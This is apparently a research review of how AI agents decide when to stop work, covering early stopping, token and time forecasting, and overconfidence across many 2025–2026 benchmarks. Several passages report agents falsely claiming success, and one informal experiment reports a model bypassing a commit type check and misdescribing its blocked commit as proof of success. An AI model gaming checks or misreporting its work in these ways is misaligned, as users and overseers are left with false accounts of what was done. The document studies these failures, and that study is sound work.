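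Search made models less likely to decline questions that had no answer. Averaged over nine models, it raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of correctly declining unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people rarely write documents about what nobody knows. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. When all the retrieved documents did so, the models declined at least 89% of the time. Three changes to the instructions in the prompts also raised the rate of declining, from 50% to between 60% and 63%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points.

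Agents trained with different rewards differ greatly in how much they search. *SAAS* (2026) compares several agents that start from the same 7B model. On questions that the model could answer without searching, two earlier agents, StepSearch and HiPRAG, searched at least 99.9% of the time. An agent whose reward penalised searching after it had enough evidence searched 45.9% of the time. Its share of redundant searches was 6.3%, against 24.3% for StepSearch. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which penalising calls reduced their number, but these agents differ in more than the penalty.

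Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, attribute wasted effort to distorted judgement. They collected 245 real sets of search results that were clearly irrelevant, so the right response was to try another query instead of opening a page. They showed each set to a model either as the outcome of its own search or as information from elsewhere. Almost all the models tested did about 15–30% better when the results were presented as coming from elsewhere.

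This does not necessarily contradict the finding that agents judge their own results accurately, because *From Inertia to Objectivity* measured which action the model chose, not whether it called the results useless. A model that recognised the results as useless and opened a page anyway would get the same score as one that misjudged them. The paper also used real web results, which are harder to dismiss than paragraphs about an unrelated subject.

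Agents normally have to judge for themselves when a search tool has stopped helping, because a search engine returns its nearest matches even when none of them is relevant. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests what happens when the tool returns a refusal instead, and finds that the wording of the refusal determines whether agents decline to answer.

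## Do agents also stop too early?

Agents continued long, futile runs in ImpasseBench and the search experiments, but agents also end runs with work unfinished and budget left. On some benchmarks, stopping too early is the more common failure.

An agent can fail to finish a task in three ways that a success score doesn't distinguish. It may wrongly judge the work complete, give up despite judging it incomplete, or run out of budget while still working. In the first case, the agent needs to check its work better. In the second, giving up may not be a mistake if the remaining work wasn't worth the effort. A larger budget can help only in the third.

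### Unfinished work with time left

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tests 17 models on 46 command-line tasks that take hundreds of steps, such as repairing a climate-data pipeline or reproducing an experiment from a research paper. A program scores each subtask from 0 to 1, and the reward R is the weighted average of these scores. With four equally weighted subtasks, an agent that completes two and gets halfway through a third earns 0.625. A task counts as solved if R is at least 0.95.

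Agents solved the task in only 50 of 782 runs. In 241 runs they scored below 0.05, and in the remaining 491 they made partial progress that a pass-or-fail grade would not have shown.

The breakdown of how runs ended covers 660 of the 732 unsolved runs. In 518 of them (79%), the agent was still working when the 90 minutes ran out, and in 124 (19%) it ended the run itself. The rest were harness errors. Running out of time was about four times as common as stopping early. The timed-out runs weren't close to completion. Their average rewards were between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model.

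Models differed more in how far they got before stopping on their own. The average reward at an early exit was 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code, 0.42 for MiniMax M3 and 0.11 for Kimi K2.6. The other models averaged between 0.22 and 0.39. Li and colleagues describe Kimi K2.6 as abandoning its tasks, but a low score doesn't show whether the model had an accurate estimate of how much work was left.

In 14 early exits, which Li and colleagues call false finishes, the agent had already earned a reward of at least 0.75. Half came from one legal task, on which seven models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Across the benchmark, hidden tests account for most of the reward and use harder inputs than the visible tests. An agent that had passed every visible test may therefore have had little evidence that anything was wrong, although it had plenty of time to look.

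Agents can stop early much more often as tasks grow. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks. They measured a task's size by the number of tokens in the tool calls and results of a successful reference run, which ranged from 64,000 to 1 million. Each agent could make as many tool calls as the reference run, plus a margin.

They then looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. On the smallest tasks, the agent had met fewer than a quarter of its goals and left more than half of its calls unused in 2.4% of these runs. The share was 15.3% on medium-sized tasks and 54.0% on the largest.

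On the largest tasks, more work could still lead to success. Among runs on these tasks that hit a business error, 5.3% succeeded within the number of calls the reference run used, and 27.4% succeeded within that number plus the margin. These agents kept going, so the ones that quit might have gained less from continuing. The harness also summarised an agent's history once it reached about 200,000 tokens, so some agents may have lost track of what was left to do.

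Whether an agent stops early or reaches its action limit depends heavily on the model. In *BABA-Bench*, all 87 incomplete runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before the limit, while Inkling reached it in 54% of its runs. When the researchers gave Gemini a verified route to a valid solution, the share of its runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. Its early stops were probably due more to failing to find a route than to a tendency to avoid further steps.

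### Goals with a fixed count

An agent asked for 100 items can tell whether it has finished by counting. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to search a software project for 10, 25, 50 or 100 files or other items matching a description. They set nine tasks at each target, 36 in all, and a verifier accepted or rejected every submission. The limit rose from 30 steps for 10 items to 180 for 100.

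Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, attempted the 50-item and 100-item tasks. Both had instructions to continue until they reached the target, and they could look up their current count. Each succeeded on seven of nine tasks at 50 items and three of nine at 100. Telling them to keep a checklist of accepted items, searches and the number remaining didn't change either agent's success rate.

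Cai and colleagues also ran three models in a simpler harness and recorded how the runs ended. In the table, "stopped early" means the agent asked the user for help, or finished without claiming success, before reaching the target.

| Model | Harness | Reached the target | Stopped early | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | standard | 8.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | with memory | 5.6% | 58.3% | 0.0% |
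| GPT-4.1 mini | with progress tracking | 72.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 30.6% | 8.3% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | with memory | 47.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | with progress tracking | 72.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | standard | 16.7% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | with memory | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | with progress tracking | 77.8% | 0.0% | 22.2% |

When a row adds up to less than 100%, the remaining runs presumably ended with the agent falsely claiming to have finished, which Cai and colleagues count separately.

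On the same tasks in the same standard harness, GPT-4.1 mini nearly always ran out of steps, while GPT-5.4 usually stopped early. With a record of past actions and submissions, GPT-4.1 mini went from never stopping early to stopping early in most runs, but it was no more successful. A fixed tendency to continue, learned in training, can't explain that change.

The progress-tracking controller is software in the harness that records which items the agent has submitted and which pages of search results it has seen. It filters out duplicates, moves a repeated search to the next page and prevents the run from ending before the agent reaches the target. It raised success rates to between 69% and 78% across the three models and two harnesses.

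Refusing to let the agent end the run contributed little. When Cai and colleagues blocked early endings but left out the tracking, GPT-5.4's success in the harness shown above rose only from 16.7% to 22.2%, and about three-quarters of its submissions were duplicates. Most of its early stops therefore did little to lower its success, because without better tracking it would have spent the extra steps repeating itself. Part of the controller's gain also came from doing some of the agent's work. GPT-4.1's success fell from 72.2% to 44.4% when the controller no longer submitted documents that the search had already found.

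In a second set of tasks, the agents had to complete between 3 and 20 small data jobs, each with its own check. No agent reached the target in the standard harnesses or when early endings were blocked, but a similar controller raised success to 25–50%. In one standard harness, GPT-5.4 stopped early in 46% of its runs and ran out of steps in the remaining 54%. In the other, it ran out of steps in every run.

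### Giving up on a long list of repairs

A small, informal experiment tested whether an agent gives up sooner when it sees more work ahead. The model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had almost never reached the step limit in ImpasseBench. The researchers asked it to add a file to a Python project, install a script that blocks any commit (a saved set of changes) that fails a type check, and then fix any type errors and commit its work. The project already contained 10, 51 or 258 type errors. They ran each version 100 times, with a limit of 100 steps per run.

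| Errors at the start | Runs that quit without committing | Quitting runs with no repair attempted | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

With more errors, the model quit somewhat more often and was far less likely to try a repair first. It didn't detectably cheat more, bypassing the check in 25, 33 and 22 runs respectively, but the experiment could only have detected a change of about 19 percentage points or more.

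The researchers then added a sentence about grading to the version with 258 errors. When they told the model that partial fixes earned no credit, it began a repair that reduced the error count in only 1 of 100 runs. When they promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed, it did so in 41. None of those 41 runs fixed every error, and 18 ran out of steps during the repair. The count of 41 may be somewhat too high, because at least one run lowered its error count by 257 by introducing a syntax error, which can stop the checker from reporting other errors.

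The researchers interpret the quitting as a reflex triggered by the error count, because the model never estimated how long the repairs would take. But quitting can be the right choice under all-or-nothing grading, where an agent with almost no chance of fixing all 258 errors in 100 steps gains nothing by fixing 50. Proportional credit makes each fix worth something, so the stopping rule recommends more effort, and the model's behavior shifted that way. A real user would probably have valued partial repairs in every version, and would at least have wanted an honest report. Instead, the model sometimes presented the blocked commit as proof that its script worked, or claimed that the existing errors weren't part of the task.

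### What agents report when they stop

When an agent stops too early, its final message helps show whether it gave up or wrongly believed it had finished. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs by their last message. The agent claimed success in 36%, admitted it hadn't finished in 44%, and was unclear in the rest. It falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs, where a simulated customer could also check whether the problem was fixed. The rate of false claims ranged from 13% to 79% across models.

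In BABA-Bench, agents ended 744 runs with work undone. Reviewers found 233 clear but false claims of completion, which is less than a third of those runs even if every claim came from one of them. In the rest, the agent admitted that work was still open or gave a mixed account. The reviewers agreed only moderately on these labels, so the split is approximate.

An agent can falsely claim success without having come close to finishing. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that act in simulated physical environments. Depending on the model, 65–88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. A false claim also doesn't prove that the agent believed it had succeeded, since it may have learned to claim success whatever it expects. An agent that runs out of budget makes no claim, so *CodeActionBench* (2026) counts missing claims separately from wrong ones.

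Some recent agents are good at judging when they have finished. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 21 command-line tasks, three times each. When the model asked to finish, its work passed 87% of the time. Seven of its 17 failures followed such a request, and the other ten runs ended at a time or spending limit. These tasks were much shorter than those of Li and colleagues, averaging 13 steps per run.

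Stopping to ask for help can be premature too, as with GPT-5.6 Terra's needless handoffs in ImpasseBench.

### How the same training could cause early stops

If an agent is rewarded only when its work passes a check, it gets nothing for admitting failure. It therefore does better by claiming success, even if the work has only a 5% chance of passing. This could explain why agents claim success when they stop, but not why they stop early. With no penalty for extra steps, they would do better to improve the work first.

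The length penalties and incomplete checks described earlier can give agents a reason to stop sooner. Suppose q is 0.6, and 15 more steps of testing and repair would raise it to 0.7. At a penalty of 0.01 per step, the agent would lose 0.15 to gain 0.10, so it maximizes its expected reward by submitting at once, with a 40% chance of being wrong. This is far too early if failure would have serious consequences for the user.

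Length limits can also shorten a model's work indirectly. In *DLER* (2025), responses over a target length received no reward. Early in training, all 16 attempts at about half of the problems scored zero, mainly because they were too long. The model could learn only from easier problems, and its responses levelled off at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000. These were single responses, so the result may not apply to agents that use tools.

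The most direct evidence about agents comes from *Back to Basics* (2026), which describes a web agent trained on short exercises that each required only one or two basic skills. On a benchmark of full web tasks, its median run fell from 40 steps before training to 8 afterwards. Repeating the training without the final step of each exercise, in which the agent declares that it is done, eliminated the early stops. The agent then used all 40 of its allowed actions in 96% of runs. It succeeded on 22.5% of tasks, compared with 20.3% for the version that stopped early, a difference that could be due to chance.

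## Can agents predict how long a task will take and what it will cost?

To decide whether to continue a task, an agent needs to estimate how much more work it will take, so researchers have tested whether agents can predict how many tokens and how much time a task will require. Agents tend to underestimate the tokens and overestimate the time.

### What extra tokens bought

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran each of eight models four times on each of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, using the open-source harness OpenHands. On average, the highest of a model's four token counts on an issue was about twice the lowest. In extreme cases, token use differed by a factor of 30 between runs on the same issue.

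To see whether the extra tokens helped, the researchers ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then stopped rising. When they ranked the runs by output tokens (the text the model writes), accuracy fell at the highest token counts. In the expensive runs, the agents also viewed and edited the same files again far more often.

High spending is evidently a poor sign of success, but these results don't directly measure how much accuracy the agents would have lost by stopping sooner. A run may have become expensive because it went wrong early, and cutting it short might have left it with no patch at all.

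All eight models solved 230 of the issues, and all eight failed another 100. They generally used more tokens on the issues they all failed. The difference was less than 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop. But those issues were probably harder, and the agents couldn't see the tests that decided whether they had succeeded, so they may have had little evidence that they were failing.

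Token use also depends heavily on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per issue than GPT-5 on average, and the models ranked similarly in token use on the issues they all solved and the issues they all failed. Human difficulty ratings only weakly predict token use. Of the issues that experts expected to take over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average issue rated at under 15 minutes. To forecast its token use, an agent therefore needs to account for how it tends to work as well as for the task.

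### Forecasting tokens before starting

Bai and colleagues then had each model estimate its token use before attempting an issue. The agent could explore the code and run existing tests, but it had to report an estimate instead of fixing the bug. The prompt included a worked example and instructions to break the estimate down by phase, such as reading and debugging. Each model made three predictions per issue.

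The highest correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. At that level, a linear fit to the predictions explains only about 15% of the variation in actual use. Such forecasts might help flag unusually expensive tasks, but they are too noisy to estimate the cost of a single task.

Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so an agent that always predicted half its actual token use would still score a perfect 1. Every model tended to predict too few tokens. This bias was strongest for input tokens, which are the text a model reads. Those predictions stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions.

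Forecasting can be expensive too. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, predicting a task's cost was more than twice as expensive as doing the task. For Sonnet 4.5, the prediction cost about a third as much as the task, and for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much.

### Why later steps use more tokens

In most agent harnesses, the model rereads the whole history at every call. Suppose the first call has 10,000 input tokens and each call adds 2,000 to the history. Twenty calls use 580,000 input tokens, and forty use 1,960,000. In this example, an agent that expects to make twenty calls but makes forty will underestimate its input tokens by about 70%.

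Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but rereading that text was still the largest part of Sonnet 4.5's cost in every phase of the work.

This growth changes when an agent should stop. Suppose that, in the repair example, the first attempt costs $0.30 and each later one costs $0.05 more than the one before. The agent should stop after 9 failures. If it assumed that every attempt would cost the same as the first, it would continue until the fourteenth failure. Cursor's training penalty works the opposite way, since each further step adds less to the penalty as a run gets longer.

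### Forecasting tokens during a run

Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a forecaster that accounts for rereading. It describes any stretch of a run, A, by three numbers: the number of calls n, the growth in input length g, and a remainder b. The remainder is the stretch's total tokens minus what n calls would have used at the starting input length. If stretch B follows A, the remainder for the two together is

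b(A) + b(B) + n(B) × g(A).

The last term is the number of tokens the model uses during B to reread everything that A added. In the example above, the first twenty calls add 40,000 tokens to the history. The model rereads them in each of the next twenty calls, which uses 800,000 tokens in total.

TokenCast predicts these quantities with decision-tree models trained on completed runs. Their inputs include the task description, recent token use, test results, unfinished items on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls without progress. It also predicts the remaining tokens directly, and another model corrects the combined forecast. TokenCast updates the forecast after every call without using a language model, and all the updates in a run take about 33 milliseconds on SWE-bench Verified.

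Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs from six models on 240 tasks. They compared TokenCast with the agent's own estimate and with three methods designed to predict the length of a single response. They also compared it with always guessing the median token use in the training runs for the same model and benchmark. The table gives the average error on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens, for predicting the total before the task starts and the remaining tokens during the run.

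| Model | Before: TokenCast | Before: agent | Before: constant | During: TokenCast | During: agent | During: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 | 152 | 179 | 80 | 126 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 151 | 139 | 171 | 89 | 122 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 | 164 | 193 | 70 | 132 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 213 | 195 | 232 | 106 | 158 | 177 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 192 | 221 | 284 | 124 | 173 | 198 |
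| Llama-3.2-3B | 272 | 265 | 302 | 152 | 214 | 218 |

TokenCast's estimates before the run were more accurate than the agent's own for three models and less accurate for the other three. During the run, its error was 27–47% lower than the agent's. Across all four benchmarks, it was on average 2.2% worse than the best competing method before the run and 27.8% better after calls had finished.

During the run, the agents' own estimates had errors only 2–13% smaller than those of the constant guess, even though the agents had a record of everything they had done. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the constant reflects typical token use in past runs and they received no such calibration. The agents were also overconfident. Before the run, they gave ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes, but these contained only 53%, compared with 82% for TokenCast's ranges.

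TokenCast depends on having runs similar to the one it is forecasting. On a new type of task, its error during the run was 47% higher than the error of the agent's own estimate. After TokenCast trained on 20 tasks of the new type, its error was 15% lower than the agent's.

### Working for a requested time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well agents can work for a requested time, forecast how long a task will take, and estimate afterwards how long it took. Its 222 tasks come from 18 benchmarks and range from short science questions to research projects. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. All three could check a clock.

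To test the first skill, the researchers added a sentence to each task asking the agent to work for the whole of a specified period, from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different period each time, and the longest period was typically 16 times the shortest. This produced 1,991 usable runs.

In the table, "on time" means within 5% of the requested time. The typical deviation is the geometric mean of the factor by which runs missed the requested time, so taking twice as long and taking half as long both count as 2. The slope describes how runtime changed when the researchers requested a different time for the same task. A slope of 1 means runtime rose in proportion to the requested time, and 0 means it didn't change.

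| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Slope within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 |

When asked to work 16 times longer, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer, Sol 5.0 times and Astra 12.1 times. Fable ran over the requested time on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. On open-ended work such as optimising a program, where there is always more to try, the slope of its working time against the requested time rose to 0.77.

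Fable also started counting late. On one chemistry question with a 75-second limit, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, measured the 75 seconds from then, and answered after 15 minutes.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable and Astra in each other's harness on 34 of the tasks. Changing the harness moved the slope by about 0.15, while the two models' slopes differed by about 0.7. Most of the gap therefore comes from the model, although each agent ran each task only once per request, at maximum reasoning effort.

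Agents that finished on time didn't always work until the end. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent ran a sleep command after it appeared to have finished. In 74, it spent the last part of the run rechecking earlier work. The instruction was to work for the full period, so an agent with nothing left to do could comply only by waiting or inventing more work. Both sleeping and rechecking delay the user, but sleeping uses few tokens, and rechecking may catch a mistake.

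More time usually didn't improve the result. The score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest for 62–64% of tasks, and higher for only 23–25%. On one computer-use task, though, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

### Forecasting time and recalling it

The agents forecast how long each task would take them, then attempted it in a separate session with no requested duration or time limit. Most forecasts were too high: 83% of Sol's, 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median run took 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. The average ratio of forecast to actual time was about 3 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 1.3 for Fable.

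Astra could therefore follow a time limit closely, just by checking a clock and continuing to work until the limit, without being able to predict how long it would need. A prediction requires knowing how much work the task involves and how fast the agent will do it.

The forecasts did rise roughly in proportion to the actual times. But in an earlier pilot on rewriting programs from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted about an hour and a half for almost every task. Opus's mean forecast of 99 minutes was close to the actual mean of 85 because its runs happened to take about that long, so an accurate average doesn't show that a model can tell long tasks from short ones. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average and took 17.5.

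Agents estimated a run's elapsed time much better afterward if they could see its record. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically within a factor of 1.07 of the true time. With timestamps, other clues and hidden reasoning removed from the record, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two agents. Much of that increase came from short science questions. The agents evidently worked out the time from the record instead of sensing it.

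*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), which also tests forecasts and recall, gives the underlying reason: a model receives tokens and has no direct access to elapsed time. Timestamps don't always solve the problem. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a test called TicToc, in which agents had to decide whether their information was out of date and still made mistakes when given timestamps.

### Why token forecasts are too low and time forecasts too high

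All eight models in the token study underestimated token use, while the time forecasts of all three main AgentTime models were mostly too high. The studies used different models, and newer models might make different errors. But for the choice of model to be the whole explanation, the direction of the error would have had to reverse between the two groups.

The harnesses and tasks also differed. AgentTime swapped harnesses and found that the harness matters less than the model for following a time request, but it didn't repeat the forecasts in the swapped harnesses. SWE-bench Verified contains only software issues, while AgentTime includes questions that an agent can answer in under a minute.

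Prompts are a weaker explanation. Without the worked example, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 underestimated their token use even more. The example ended with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which may have raised their estimates. In an AgentTime pilot, replacing "complete" with "finish" changed time forecasts by only about 10%. Neither test rules out an effect from larger changes to the prompt, such as asking for a detailed breakdown instead of a single number.

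Both errors can also come from one mistaken picture of a run. Suppose an agent expects to make fewer calls than it will, but also expects each call to take longer. With the same growing history as before, its forecasts might look like this:

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 20 | 40 |
| Time per call | 60 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Total time | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Input tokens | 580,000 | 1,960,000 |

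The agent overestimates its time by a factor of two and uses more than three times the tokens it predicted. Rereading may explain part of the token underestimate, because input tokens grow with rereading and their predictions had the largest bias. The models also underestimated output tokens. Rereading can't explain that, but taking more steps than expected could. The three models in AgentTime had the same median forecast despite working at different speeds, which suggests that they don't know their own speed well.

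In a pilot, Fable 5 predicted that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol predicted about three times as long, so their estimates for themselves weren't simply the time a person would need. They may still start from human times and adjust too little, but these results can't show that. Neither project tested this directly by asking the same agents to forecast calls, tokens and time for the same tasks and then measuring all three.

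### What a cost forecast leaves out

Errors of this size would affect when an agent stops. If the repair agent believed each $0.50 attempt cost three times as much, it would quit after 2 failures and gain an average of $1.96 per task instead of $4.39. If it believed each attempt cost a third as much, it would quit after 17 failures and gain $4.16. An agent that relied on its token estimates would therefore persist somewhat too long, while one that relied mainly on its time estimates could give up far too early.

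But an agent can know the exact cost of an attempt and still decide wrongly whether to continue. Suppose the repair agent knows that an attempt costs $0.50 but starts out putting the probability that a fix exists at 0.2 instead of 0.8. The expected gain from the first attempt then looks like $0.40, which is less than the cost, so the agent never tries and loses the whole $4.39.

Forecasters like TokenCast also predict how much an agent will spend by the end of its run, whether or not it succeeds. If the agent persists too long, an accurate forecast includes the wasted steps. In ImpasseBench, Kimi K2.5 made calls after the sandbox had stopped working. A perfect forecaster would have included those calls in its total, but a reader couldn't have told from the total alone that they were futile.

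The same limitation applies to the savings that Ouyang and colleagues report. They replayed 288 GPT-5.4 runs and used TokenCast's forecasts to decide which to cut off. This policy used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. But a run that ended in failure counted as complete, so the replay doesn't show how many of the solved tasks would still have been solved.

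## Can agents judge whether more effort will succeed?

To test how well agents judge their chance of success, researchers mostly ask them for a percentage and compare it with what happened. The percentages are usually much too high, so agents that rely on them will persist too long even if they correctly weigh the value of success against the effort required.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's estimates of its chance of success can be poorly calibrated or discriminate poorly. Estimates are well calibrated if they match how often the agent succeeds, so it should complete about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. They discriminate well if tasks that will succeed get higher probabilities than tasks that will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting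 as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and solve five.

| Agent | Estimate for the five it solves | Estimate for the five it fails | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 85% | 1.0 |

Suppose two agents each estimate their chance of success on ten tasks, and each would succeed at five. Agent A gives every task a 50% chance, so it is calibrated but can't tell which tasks it would complete. Agent B ranks the tasks perfectly but is overconfident. It gives the five it would complete a chance above 85%, and the other five a chance between 50% and 85%. If a success pays $1 and a failure costs $1, an agent should accept any task with a chance above 50%, so B accepts all ten and earns nothing. If B raised its cut-off to 85%, it would accept only the five it would complete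 and earn $5. No cut-off would help A, because it would accept either every task or none, and earn nothing either way.

### Accepting and declining work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the prompt warned that a failure could have serious consequences. Most models' estimates still distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

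In a second experiment, each model received nine work contracts in a row. A contract paid $1 for a correct solution to a Python task and charged $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it would solve would earn the model an average of $0.50 per contract offered. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. Earlier contracts and results stayed in the conversation. The researchers ran the experiment with 512 sequences of contracts.

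GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing throughout. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Its discrimination hadn't improved, and its probability estimates had fallen only slightly. Declining at random would have earned nothing, so Sonnet 3.5 must have profited by requiring a higher estimate before accepting, much as agent B would by raising its cut-off. This worked because its estimates already contained some information. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also increased their profits substantially. But after eight contracts, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

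Barkan and his co-authors then tested whether the decisions followed from the stated probabilities:

1. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time.
2. In each group, they found the probability cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. For every model, nearly all decisions fell on the correct side.
3. They used the cut-offs to work out how much the model valued each amount of money.

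The third step relies on the fact that a rational agent is indifferent at its cut-off. If p is the cut-off, w is the model's current profit and u(w) is the value it places on that profit, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no profit so far has a cut-off of 0.6. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar lowers its utility 1.5 times as much as gaining one raises it. All the models were risk-averse in this way, and all assigned higher utility to more money.

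The decisions were thus roughly rational given the models' probability estimates, and the models did poorly mainly because those estimates were too high. This suggests that better estimates would produce better decisions. However, the test is fairly lenient, because a model that accepts every contract fits a cut-off perfectly, whatever its estimates are. The stakes were also always $1 each way, so the experiment can't show whether a model would raise its cut-off if failure cost more.

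### Estimates during and after a run

An agent that starts out overconfident might correct itself as it learns more about the task. To test this, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models software issues from SWE-bench Verified and a budget of 70 tool calls. After every call, the model estimated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left.

Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident during its runs, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, so at first their confidence better distinguished those tasks from the ones they would fail. But they also slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail, and later in the run their confidence distinguished the two groups less well than it had at the start. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at making this distinction as they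 worked. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used one agent to do the work and another, running the same model, to estimate its success. The estimating agent could read the code but not run it. It made estimates before the work began, at three points during the run, and after seeing the finished patch. The table shows average estimates for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues.

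| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | Finished patch | Finished patch, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini overestimated its finished patches the most, giving them a 77% chance of being correct when only 22% were. Its AUROC was 0.51, so its estimates were barely better than chance at distinguishing patches that would pass from those that would fail.

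Confidence fell during the run for all three models, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was below its actual success rate. By then, its confidence had dropped by 46 percentage points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so an agent that stopped because its confidence had fallen would have abandoned successful runs at least as readily as failed ones.

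These results differ from the Sonnet models' rising confidence, perhaps because the two teams asked in different ways. Barkan and his co-authors questioned an agent about work it was still doing. Kaddour and colleagues had an estimating agent review a run from outside, with a prompt that told it to look for signs of confusion.

Telling the reviewer to find bugs in the finished patch lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell equally for good and bad patches, so subtracting a constant would have had the same effect. For Gemini and Claude, they fell more for bad patches than for good ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). That would be an improvement in judgement, but with so few successful patches, the difference could be due to chance. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

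### How overconfidence delays stopping

Gemini's estimate of 77% is 3.5 times its actual success rate of 22%. Suppose the repair agent from the opening example overestimates its next attempt's chance of success by the same factor. The agent has no preference for finishing, knows that each attempt costs $0.50, and stops as soon as it estimates that the expected gain from another attempt is less than $0.50.

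The agent should stop after 12 failures, but it then believes the next attempt is worth $1.51 instead of $0.43, and it continues until it has failed 18 times. This lowers its average net gain per task from $4.39 to $4.09. Correcting this would require charging the agent $1.75 an attempt, 3.5 times the true cost. Charging the true cost wouldn't be enough, because the agent already takes it into account.

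Overconfidence alone therefore makes this agent persist too long. The effect is modest here because the agent lowers its estimate after every failure. If its confidence stayed at 77%, it would never have a reason to stop.

### Asking an agent whether it can still finish

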